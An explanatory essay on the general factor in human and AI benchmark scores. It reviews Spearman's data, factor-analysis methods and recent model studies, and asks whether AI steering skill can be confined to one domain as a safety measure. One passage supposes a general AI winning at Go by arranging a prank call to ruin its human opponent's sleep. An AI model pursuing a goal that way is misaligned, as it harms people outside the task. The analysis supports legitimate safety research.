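# What a general factor in AI capabilities implies for confining AI skill to narrow domains

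## What a general factor is and what confining a skill would mean

A general factor is a single score, calculated from the results of many different tests, that accounts for much of the variation those tests share. Psychologists have studied one in human test results since 1904, usually under the name *g*. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Some people infer from such findings that skill at getting results in the world comes from one common ability, so nobody could build an AI system with a great deal of that skill in one field and little of it elsewhere.

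### Spearman's finding

The statistical idea goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he ranked boys at a preparatory school on four school subjects, on musical talent, and on how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation of 1 means that a boy's rank on one measure exactly determines his rank on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that the two ranks show no tendency to rise or fall together.

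| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, including those between pairs that seem to have little in common. Boys' standing in music correlated more strongly with their standing in classics (0.63) than with their ear for pitch (0.40). When every test in a set correlates positively with every other across the individuals tested, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and he postponed discussing what that function might be.

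One school is thin evidence, but many other studies have found the same pattern. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* that the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. In every study, all the tests correlated positively, and a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more. Ilić and Gignac give a similar range for people, 40 to 50%, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50.

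### Extracting a first principal component

One common way to calculate percentages like these is to find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variation in those scores.

The analyst first rescales every test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so three tests have a total variance of 3. The analyst then puts the correlations between the tests in a square table, called the correlation matrix, and finds its eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a set of weights that the matrix multiplies by the same number, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue contains the weights of the first component, and that eigenvalue equals the variance the component captures.

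Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. The matrix is then

1.0  0.8  0.8
0.8  1.0  0.8
0.8  0.8  1.0

Every pair of tests has the same correlation, so a natural guess is that the weights are equal. Multiplying any row of the correlation matrix by the weights (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the weights keep their proportions and 2.6 is the eigenvalue. The component therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or 87%. In this example, it amounts to each individual's average score across the three tests.

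A test's loading is its correlation with the component, which here is √(2.6 / 3), or about 0.93, for each test. The remaining 13% of the variance belongs to two minor components with eigenvalues of 0.2 each. These are contrasts, which separate individuals who do better on one test than on another. A specialist who is very good at the first test and poor at the other two would have an extreme score on a contrast. A sample in which the first component accounts for 87% of the variance contains few such specialists.

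The 87% should be compared with the third of the variance that each component would explain if the three tests were uncorrelated. When *k* tests all share one correlation *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, which falls towards *r* as the number of tests grows. This is why human tests, with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50, yield a first factor that explains roughly that share of the variance. The same procedure applied to Spearman's table gives a first eigenvalue of about 4.1 out of 6, or 68%, with loadings from about 0.94 for classics to 0.72 for music.

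Published figures also vary with the method. A principal component draws on all the variance in the tests, including what is unique to each, whereas a common factor, in the strict statistical sense, accounts only for the variance they share. In the three-test example, the common factor would account for 80% of the variance and the component for 87%. The gap can be wider in real data. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which uses data from a large British health study, found that the first component of four cognitive tests accounted for 55% of the variance and a common factor for 40%. Comparing one study's component with another study's factor can therefore suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

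### A summary of differences, without a cause

This arithmetic uses only the correlations between the tests, not their causes, so any process that produced the same correlations would produce the same component.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that if all the correlations in a set of tests are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test loads positively, whether or not a single cause produces the scores. When he reduced ten attributes of different car models to a few factors, the leading one rose with price, weight, length, horsepower and everything else except fuel economy. This factor roughly measures a car's size. It is a convenient description, but no single part of the car produces it. Shalizi also generated a thousand sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, with no cause behind them, and a single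 factor described 47% of the variance on average. A share of 40 or 50% is therefore weak evidence of a single underlying ability.

Deary and colleagues take a much more favourable view of *g*, and they reject the claim that it is a necessary outcome of the statistical method. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a general factor follows mathematically once the correlations are all positive, but researchers had to test people to find out that they are, and could have found otherwise. Deary and colleagues add that when a large group takes two different and varied sets of tests, the two general factors rank its members in much the same order, so the factor is not just a product of the particular tests chosen. They are as cautious as Shalizi about the cause. They write that what produces the correlations in people remains a mystery, and psychologists have proposed everything from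 one mental ability to a great many overlapping ones.

The factor also describes differences between the individuals tested, so it does not reflect an ability that every member of the sample has to the same degree, even if the tests depend heavily on that ability. The correlations among test scores also depend on how widely ability varies in the sample. Spearman remarked that university students, having been selected for admission, are more alike in ability than schoolchildren, and that this lowers the correlations. Mixing very weak performers with very strong ones raises the correlations.

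A general factor that describes differences between people does not necessarily describe how abilities vary together within one person. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. In their study, 101 young adults did nine tasks of memory and mental speed on about 100 separate days. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as studies usually find. The researchers also checked whether each person's good days on one task were good days on the rest. The general factor was much less prominent in this second comparison, and its pattern varied from person to person.

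Day-to-day fluctuation in people differs greatly from the training of an AI system, so the result does not carry over directly, but the same logical gap applies. A correlation across many systems shows that those good at one skill are usually good at another. It does not show how improving one skill within a single system affects the other, which is what someone who wants to restrict that system's skills needs to know.

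### Prediction and steering

The engineering idea concerns one kind of skill, steering outcomes, which means choosing actions because they make a preferred result more likely. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody should build superhuman AI under present conditions. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, they divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering.

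Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and it can be measured objectively. Suppose a forecaster believes that the sky will be blue with probability 80%. If the score were the probability given to whatever then happened, claiming 100% would score 0.8 on average, while an honest 80% would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the forecaster would do best by exaggerating. Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. An honest 80% then scores about −0.50 on average, a claim of 90% scores about −0.54, and a claim of 100% scores negative infinity if the sky is not blue. Two forecasters who start from the same information and keep improving will tend to agree, because their predictions are checked against the same reality.

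Steering has no such point of agreement, because it can be aimed at different goals. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. Roughly, it holds that anything that pursues some outcomes over others without wasting resources behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and records how much better one is than another. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is.

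Steering is also a skill, even though the choice of destination is free. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes this in a footnote, with the example of an instructor who can teach someone to drive without knowing where the pupil means to go. Any argument from a general factor has to be about this driving skill, because a factor built from test scores measures how well systems do by standards the tests have already set.

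Prediction and steering also overlap in practice. A physicist who wants better predictions may have to design an experiment, find halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a very strong predictor would have to do some steering.

Systems differ in how well they steer and in the range of causes they steer through. At the low extreme, a thermostat responds to one measurement by switching the heating on or off, following a rule its designer chose in advance. A Go program compares long sequences of moves and picks those that lead towards a win, but it steers only through moves on the board. A real match also depends on whether the opponent slept well, whether the clock works and what the organisers decide, and a program built only to choose legal moves can't represent or use any of these. The manager of a company may be a much weaker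 Go player than the program and still steer through a far wider range of causes, including hiring, prices, contracts, persuasion and the law, each of which affects the others.

### Two routes to confinement

Confinement means building a system that is highly skilled in one domain but lacks comparable skill in others and cannot easily acquire it. In the terms just used, such a system steers strongly over a deliberately narrow range of causes.

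The definition excludes some arrangements that can look like confinement. If a system understands people and institutions well but its operators let it output only Go moves, its access to the world is restricted but its skills are still broad, and they would matter as soon as the restriction failed. A broadly skilled system with harmless aims is not confined either. Its safety depends on what it steers toward, which its skill does not determine.

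The phrase "cannot easily acquire" makes confinement a matter of degree. Someone with enough data and computing power can add almost any skill to a system, so the useful comparison is between how much of each it takes to add the missing skill and how much it takes to build that skill from nothing. If a few hours of further training would supply the skill, the system was only weakly confined.

Developers could try to confine a skill by training a system in only one domain from the start. This clearly works for some bounded domains, those with fixed rules and a fixed set of moves, and the supplement gives the chess program Stockfish as an example of powerful steering in a narrow domain. Open-ended work is harder to confine. A system that runs a supply chain or a research programme has to deal with people, money, machines and software, so training it on that one domain may already teach it much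 of what developers hoped to leave out.

Alternatively, developers could build a general system that lacks certain skills, either by keeping the relevant material out of its training or by removing the skills afterwards. The danger is that the remaining skills are enough to rebuild the missing ones. A system that reads chemistry papers, writes code and plans experiments may need little help to work out a neighbouring subject that its developers withheld.

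Does the existence of a general factor in the test scores of AI models show that confinement must fail by both of these routes?

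## How strongly AI models' scores rise and fall together

Both sides of the dispute about confinement accept that AI models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Since 2023, researchers have measured the strength of this pattern in several ways and reached different figures.

### The 2024 measurement

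Ilić and Gignac took their data in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and test results. It listed 3,862 models, many of them near-copies, because anyone can download an open model, adjust it slightly and upload the result under a new name. Near-copies can distort the correlations. If a sample consisted mostly of copies of one model that is good at everything and one that is bad at everything, the same group would score higher on every test, and all the correlations would approach 1.

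A clustering program first removed essentially redundant entries, which left 2,680. Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the site, and one more was a duplicate whose name differed only in its capital letters, so 2,415 remained. The strictest filter kept only one of any two models that had the same number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and names that could be made identical by changing 20 characters or fewer, which left 591. Names are a crude guide to how different two models are, but the results for these 591 were very similar to those for all 2,415 and for a sample of 1,599 that the researchers picked by judgement.

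Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The other three covered arithmetic word problems, everyday situations that the model had to continue sensibly, and ambiguous sentences. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The highest, 0.98 and 0.99, were among three sets of factual questions (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge), which ranked models almost identically. The lowest, 0.35, was between two short tests that both used elementary mathematics questions, so tests on similar subjects do not always rank models similarly.

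Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general factor with four narrower ones beneath it, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, as in research on people. That structure produced negative variances, which are impossible, so they explored alternatives and settled on a general factor plus one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with loadings from 0.64 to 0.96. Because they chose this structure after seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, but the positive correlations don't depend on which structure they chose.

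The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 that is usual for people. Part of the difference comes from more consistent measurement. Psychologists express a test's consistency as a reliability between 0 and 1. Random error lowers the correlation between two tests, and if both have the same reliability, dividing the observed correlation by it gives an estimate of the correlation without that error. The median reliability of the model tests was 0.97, which raises 0.73 only to about 0.75. Ilić and Gignac cite a reliability of 0.88 for the parts of a standard adult intelligence test, but think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. These values would raise a human correlation of 0.50 to between 0.57 and 0.67, which is still below the models' 0.75.

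The narrow range of tests probably explains some of the rest. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. When psychologists use only the verbal parts of that same intelligence test, the average human correlation rises to between 0.55 and 0.60.

The lack of spatial tests is one reason Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". They also doubt whether the scores show intelligence. Gignac had argued in earlier work that an intelligence test must use problems that are new to the test-taker, and language models learn from so much text that a high score may reflect achievement, meaning that the model has already studied the material. The 2024 data can't show whether the scores reflect intelligence or achievement.

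### Agreement across subjects

A high average correlation could hide separate abilities if tests of the same subject agreed closely and tests of different subjects did not. To check for this, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It used rank correlations, which compare only the order in which two benchmarks place the models, because a benchmark's scores stop rising as models approach full marks. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary, but as 15 in its description of the method and in its newsletter.

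The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 matters more for confinement than the overall figure does. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains why with a standard from psychology. To show that a set of benchmarks measures mathematical ability, their scores must correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other subjects, such as geography or history. Otherwise the scores give no reason to distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks. By this standard, Epoch's data contain only limited evidence of distinct abilities.

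The individual correlations behind these medians are rough. Few models have taken every benchmark, so Epoch kept only benchmarks where each pair had at least five models in common. If two benchmarks rank five models identically, moving one model two places in one ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.7, and two random rankings of five would agree at least that well about 12% of the time. A median over a hundred or so pairs is steadier than any single correlation, but the pairs share many of the same models, so they are not independent.

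### Three analyses from 2026

Later studies used newer models or many more questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The study used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This method repeats the calculation on a table of random numbers of the same size and keeps only the factors that are larger than the random ones. Only one factor met this test. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

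Haznitrama and colleagues think models' scores rise and fall together partly because of a fault in the benchmarks, many of which they believe measure the same thing. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the correlation was only 0.09 for one of the tests, the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which a model works out which figure completes a grid of abstract patterns. Ten models are too few to put much weight on that number, but it shows how a set of standard benchmarks could miss an ability on which models differ.

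In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) avoided missing scores by running the tests themselves. They gave 65 models from 26 organisations the same 109,564 questions, covering 163 tasks, and scored all answers within one evaluation framework. The first component explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to three components passed a parallel analysis.

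These two results are compatible, because a component can be too large to be due to chance and still be much smaller than the first component. With 163 tasks, a component that explained only 3% of the variance would explain as much as about five individual tasks contribute.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether the extra dimensions were useful. They used a statistical model to predict an AI model's scores on 112 new tasks from some of its answers on other tasks. With 16 answers, a version with three dimensions of ability, one of them general, came within 7 percentage points on average. A version with a single ability did about as well when it had few answers, but with 128 answers, the three-dimensional version had the smaller error on every task. So the general factor gives a good first estimate of what a model can do, and the smaller factors add information about where it is stronger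 or weaker. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and used mostly short tasks with clear right answers.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used a confirmatory analysis, which tests how well structures specified in advance reproduce the observed correlations, rather than deriving the factors from the data as an exploratory analysis does. The paper compared six structures, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models on six benchmarks.

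A structure with six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark, reproduced the correlations worst, with an error of 0.09 on a standard index where 0 is a perfect fit. A single general factor reduced the error to 0.06, and a general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark reduced it to 0.05. Hardy and colleagues preferred this combined structure, which also best predicted answers withheld from the fitting. Its average error on those answers was 0.21, only slightly below 0.22 for the six unrelated abilities and 0.23 for the single factor. A model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict its next answer well, so the evidence for a common factor comes mainly from the correlations between benchmarks.

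The researchers caution that the kind of structure they preferred is known to exaggerate the general factor in studies of people, and that nobody has established whether it does the same for language models. Some of the more flexible structures still fit well after the researchers shuffled the questions at random among the benchmarks, so a good fit doesn't prove that the benchmark labels mark real divisions between abilities. They also note that many of the leaderboard's entries were variants of a few base models.

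A model's exact position on the general factor is also uncertain. When Hardy and colleagues estimated it while accounting for model size, how developers had adapted each model, and who had submitted it, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A strong general factor can therefore rank a wide range of models reliably while giving little information about which of the best models is better.

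### Why the percentages differ

The figures of 66%, 75% and almost 70% come from different methods, so they do not show that the factor has grown since 2024. Ilić and Gignac's 65.6% excludes the variance explained by their narrower factor. The first principal component calculated from their published correlations explains at least 75%, as much as the single factor did in the 2026 study of 156 models. The choice of method alone can account for a difference of about ten points.

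The choice of tests and models makes a larger difference. Kearns summarises two earlier studies with very different results. Burnell and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 34 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 and three distinguishable factors, the largest of which explained 33% of the variance that the tasks shared. Those factors were positively correlated, so the study does not show that the abilities are independent. Ruan and colleagues (2024) examined 77 models on only seven benchmarks and found that the first component explained about 80% of the variance.

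Adding similar tests to a battery gives more weight to whatever those tests have in common. If a researcher entered the same mathematics test ten times, the first component would become a measure of mathematics. The batteries described here are not that repetitive, but the 2024 study includes three almost interchangeable factual tests, which shift its first component toward what they share.

Including models from very different years also raises the correlations. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and half are new, and scores on two tests are uncorrelated within each half. If the new models score three within-group standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation across the whole sample will be 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. (Each group's average lies 1.5 standard deviations from the overall average, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to a within-group covariance of 0 and a within-group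 variance of 1.) The general factor would then reflect improvement in both skills over time, and would not be evidence about whether the two go together in models of the same age.

Epoch warns that this affects its own figures. Its results for METR Time Horizons, a benchmark that estimates how long a task models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its results for Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, cover only models released since December 2024, whose rankings can differ more from test to test. Missing scores make the problem worse, because older models have rarely been run on the newest benchmarks, so each correlation describes a different selection of models.

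Kearns raises a further difficulty about principal components. A factor model treats each score as the sum of two parts:

score = (loading × ability) + error specific to the test

If there are several abilities, each has its own loading. Principal component analysis leaves out the error term, so it assumes that tests have no errors of their own. But small changes in a question's wording or the required answer format can change a model's score considerably. If a benchmark accepts only answers in an unusual format and some capable models fail to follow it, a factor model can attribute their lost marks to that benchmark's error, whereas principal component analysis has to treat them as a difference in capability.

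Such errors can make the general factor look weaker or stronger. Errors that affect only one test tend to lower its correlations with the others. When several tests share a source of error, such as the same multiple-choice format, the correlations among those tests can rise, and the shared error may then look like an ability in a factor model. Hardy and colleagues found that many questions were still related after accounting for every factor in their best structure, and they suggest that shared features of the evaluation are one cause.

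Kearns also suspects that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. Using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 sets of reasoning questions, he compared the usual methods with his own statistical model, in which size influences abilities and each test has its own error. In his model, the dominant factor disappeared, and scores on unseen sets of questions were predicted better than by a method based on principal components. But the general factor was not simply a measure of size in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where the number of parameters explained only about a quarter of its variation.

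### Abilities defined in advance

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues object that factor analysis finds only what the chosen tests can reveal. Better statistics can't recover an ability that the tests never measured. If no test in a battery requires negotiation, for instance, no negotiation factor can emerge. The analysis also can't separate two skills if every test needs both in the same proportion.

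Their alternative, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), first rates every question on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of particular subjects, and judging what one does and does not know. A language model assigns the ratings, using written descriptions of what each level demands. The researchers then look at how a given AI model's success rate falls as the demands rise, and define its ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile of 18 abilities, whose definitions do not change when researchers add more models to the sample.

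Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks, which contained 16,108 questions by Krumdick and colleagues' count. Many benchmarks needed abilities other than the one they were meant to test, which can make scores on tests with different names correlate. The profiles also differed in shape. A model's size strongly affected its knowledge, while training models to reason step by step helped more with the reasoning scales. The ratings were also better than the other methods the researchers tried at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, including questions from unfamiliar benchmarks.

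This doesn't contradict the factor analyses. One model can score higher than another on all 18 scales and still have a different profile of relative strengths and weaknesses. A general factor mostly reflects the difference in overall level. ADeLe also has a weakness that factor analysis does not. It requires researchers to decide beforehand which abilities exist and how to describe them, and a different set of scales might have produced different profiles.

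The strong positive correlation is well established. It has appeared in samples of a few dozen models and of several thousand, with several statistical methods, and in Krumdick and colleagues' data, where every model answered the same questions. Any single percentage is less certain because it depends on which tests and models the researchers include.

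## The argument that steering skill cannot be kept to one domain

The benchmark studies show that AI models' scores rise and fall together. It takes several more steps to get from there to the claim that nobody can confine a powerful steering skill:

1. Models that score well in one domain tend to score well in others.
2. One common ability explains this.
3. That ability includes modelling causes and choosing actions by their results, so it includes steering.
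4. High skill in any hard domain requires a great deal of that ability.
5. A system that is highly skilled in one hard domain therefore has comparable skill in the others, or is close to having it.

The data directly support only the first of these claims. A general factor does not show why the scores correlate, and a rival explanation is that developers train the same models on many skills at once. Most of the benchmarks are questions with set answers, so they are also poor evidence that what the models have in common includes steering. The claim about hard domains is about what tasks require, which no correlation can establish. For example, even if every existing model that played chess well also wrote good essays, someone could still build a chess program that can't write.

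The conclusion also depends on an assumption about how much extra training a second skill requires. Suppose that building a skill from nothing takes 100 units of training, and that a share *s* of those units builds abilities that a second skill also uses. Adding the second skill then takes 100 × (1 − *s*) units. If *s* is 0.95, the second skill takes only 5 more units, so a system with the first skill was barely confined. If *s* is 0.2, it takes 80 more, almost as much as starting again. Correlations between scores do not measure *s*. More expensive phones tend to have both better cameras and better speakers, even though a better camera does not improve the speaker.

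So people who expect confinement to fail need reasons to think that *s* is large for the skills that matter, and their best-developed reasons depend little on test scores.

### Flying machines and pigeons

The fullest statement of the case is *General intelligence*, a wiki page on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk. It defines general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn a far wider variety of domains than chimpanzees can, without a separate instinct for each. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

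The page distinguishes this idea from *g*, the general factor in human test scores. It says *g* is some evidence for general intelligence, because without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either, but that this is "not the main argument or the most important evidence". The argument is about what separates humans from other species, whereas *g* measures variation among humans.

For comparison, a researcher who measured the speed and turning radius of many pigeons might well find a general factor of flying ability, since a healthy pigeon is likely to do better than a sick one on every measure. That factor would help predict how fast a particular pigeon flies, but it would be almost useless to someone trying to build the first flying machine, who needs to know how birds stay in the air at all. Pigeons stay up because they have wings, but since all the pigeons in the sample have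 wings, wings explain none of the differences between them.

Nearly every human has whatever makes our species capable of science and engineering, so it may contribute very little to differences in people's test scores. Yudkowsky makes the related claim that all humans, from the least able to Einstein, occupy a very narrow band of the possible range of cognitive performance. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, discusses this claim in *The range of human intelligence* and cautions that performance across very different minds is hard to place on a single scale.

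The general factor has to be interpreted slightly differently in AI models than in people. Models from GPT-2 to those of late 2025 differ so much in ability that comparing them is more like comparing species than comparing members of one species. But nearly all of them are language models that learned from large amounts of text, and a design they share can't explain the differences between them. Mixing generations also raises the correlations between scores on different tests, whatever the cause. The best case for domain-general ability therefore does not depend on the positive manifold, the tendency of those scores to correlate positively, in people or in AI models.

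### Humans and chimpanzees

According to the wiki page, chimpanzees have 95% of our DNA and a brain about a third the size of ours. Yet humans are better than chimpanzees at learning an enormous number of different things. Humans have landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and chimpanzees are nowhere near doing either. *General intelligence* treats this broad advantage as a much stronger hint of a common ability than anything in the study of IQ.

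Human evolution strengthens this argument, because natural selection never favored skill in rocket engineering or number theory. Our ancestors survived by finding food, making tools and outwitting one another, and the abilities they used later proved useful for calculus. If an AI system did something similar, researchers would call it transfer, meaning that training on some tasks had improved performance on others.

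People have to study calculus for years, however, so evolution supplied a very flexible capacity to learn rather than the skill itself. That capacity is still a problem for confinement, since a confined system must be unable to acquire other skills easily, but the evidence applies only to systems that learn about as flexibly as people do.

Early humans also faced problems in many domains, including weather, animals, plants, tools, injuries, and other people with plans of their own. The comparison with chimpanzees suggests that pressure to solve many kinds of problem can produce an ability that works on still more kinds. It doesn't show that pressure to solve one kind of problem, however difficult, would have the same effect.

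One writer, quoted in a discussion of *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, argues that a human in isolation is hardly more capable than a chimpanzee. On this view, most of the difference comes from knowledge that societies accumulate over generations, and a person raised by chimpanzees would not build rockets. A reply in the same discussion is that humans can learn language, and there is no recorded case of a chimpanzee doing so.

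That reply does identify a difference between individuals. But language also lets people accumulate so much knowledge, so a single specialised skill might account for much of human breadth. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence for a general problem-solving ability. That would still be little reason to feel reassured about current AI models, because they already have language and start from much of what humanity has written.

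### Shared subproblems

If one ability helps with so many tasks, the tasks must have something in common that is not obvious. *General intelligence* illustrates this with an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To him, captaining a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear look unrelated, and learning one does not teach a person the others. A modern observer might notice that all three require correcting movements while making them, which neuroscientists associate with the cerebellum. They also require plans made of smaller, well-practised routines, which one hypothesis attributes to the cerebral cortex. A species with a better cerebellum and cortex would then be better at all three.

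This is a deliberate oversimplification. The page's actual, much less specific hypothesis is that an unknown number of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones, and larger brains made humans better at subproblems that occur in many tasks. The "one common ability" in the argument may therefore be several abilities that happened to emerge together in humans, in which case a developer might be able to give an AI some of them without the rest.

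The page argues that people probably underestimate how much different tasks have in common, because they can easily see surface differences but need a theory to see the shared mental work. Learning about the brain has made tasks look more alike than they did to the Greek. Learning more should continue that trend, so a reasonable person should assume now that tasks have more in common than they appear to.

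This argument would be more convincing if research had revealed only hidden similarities, as research on the brain may have done, but research on AI has also revealed hidden differences. According to the page itself, some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general intelligence, and they were wrong. People have made errors in both directions, so the history of the subject gives no clear reason to adjust in one of them.

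The same page argues against the idea of an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things, using the example of an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving a red car is almost identical to driving a blue one, so a system that can handle any blue car on any road has already solved the problems that red cars pose. The developers would have to add a feature that stopped the system from driving red cars, and if that feature failed, the system could drive them immediately.

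Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme. A few lines of code can play it perfectly, so it doesn't require an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. In the calculation above, *s* is close to 1 for blue and red cars and close to 0 for tic-tac-toe and recognising cats in photographs. We can't tell from these examples where chemistry, persuasion, software engineering and military planning fall.

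Several proposals for safer AI depend on whether steering skill can be kept to one domain. One is an AI that makes excellent predictions but would need much more work before it could act on them. Another is an AI that only draws up plans for people to carry out. A third is a superhuman engineer with a poor understanding of human psychology. The wiki page lists this third system as a plausible position about what an AI might know "at a given moment". Someone who gives general intelligence a central role could accept that such a system might exist for a while, but would doubt that it would stay ignorant of psychology once it had the opportunity to learn.

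### Winning at Go by disturbing a player's sleep

Another argument for breadth is that causes outside a domain can affect outcomes within it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, planned using only legal moves, so it could not have arranged a late-night prank call to leave him tired for the next day's game. A much more general system trying to win might have found that option.

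*General intelligence* says that to arrive at this plan, the system would have to learn that it has a human opponent, that humans play worse after a bad night's sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them up, and that some internet services can place calls. Each fact is useless without the others, so a system that understood telephones but not sleep would have no reason to prefer this plan over any other.

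Knowledge of sleep does not make a program any stronger at Go as its rules define it, and training on the game alone would never reward a program for acquiring that knowledge. AlphaGo is good evidence that a system can reach superhuman strength in a bounded domain while remaining ignorant of everything else. The example is therefore not a claim about skill at Go, though it is easily misread as one.

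A match against a person takes place in the world, so there are far more ways to influence its result than making moves in the game. To choose well among them, a system needs some understanding of every domain its plan involves. The same is true of open-ended work, such as running a company.

This argument holds even if there is no common ability. Running the company well requires knowledge of people, contracts and machines, even if each kind of knowledge comes from a separate mechanism. Because the breadth comes from the task, the argument is more robust than one based on correlations, but it applies only to tasks whose results depend on many domains.

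Developers could also accept a system that ignores some of the available routes and gets worse results, or gets results less efficiently. A system that controls the temperature in a chemical plant might perform almost as well without knowing any human psychology, while one that negotiates mergers would lose nearly all its performance. How much performance developers would give up for confinement is partly a commercial question, which the Go example can't settle.

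### Alexander's case for a useful concept

Scott Alexander makes a more modest claim in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that intelligence is real in the ordinary way that strength is. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many separate claims about lifting, boxing and grip, and it works because those claims are nearly always all true or all false. The shorthand stops working when two people are closely matched. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing but lose to him at lifting weights, in which case there may be no fact about which man is stronger.

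Alexander gives the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, as 0.72. The correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands is 0.76, so he thinks intelligence is about as useful a concept as strength. (Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that one score accounts for in the other, so 0.72 corresponds to 52%. *General intelligence* gets this wrong when it takes Spearman's correlation of 0.67 between French and English to mean that one predicts 67% of the variation in the other. The right figure is 45%.)

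A correlation of that size makes natural specialists uncommon but not impossible. If both SAT scores follow a bell curve, people who are two standard deviations above average in mathematics will on average be about 1.4 above average on the verbal test, and only around one in fifty will score below the verbal average. Alexander's example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, whose IQ was measured at 135. That is in the top 1% of the population, which is remarkable for someone who became famous only for chess, but well short of the highest in the world.

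These correlations don't require a single cause, and Alexander lists many. Arm and leg strength are correlated because of age, health and testosterone, and because athletes train their whole bodies. Mental abilities are correlated because of nutrition, brain size and the condition of nerve fibres, and because better-educated people improve at everything that schools teach. Athletes and schools both train several skills at once, and according to the rival explanation, AI developers do the same. So Alexander defends the usefulness of the word "intelligence" without showing that one ability produces the correlations.

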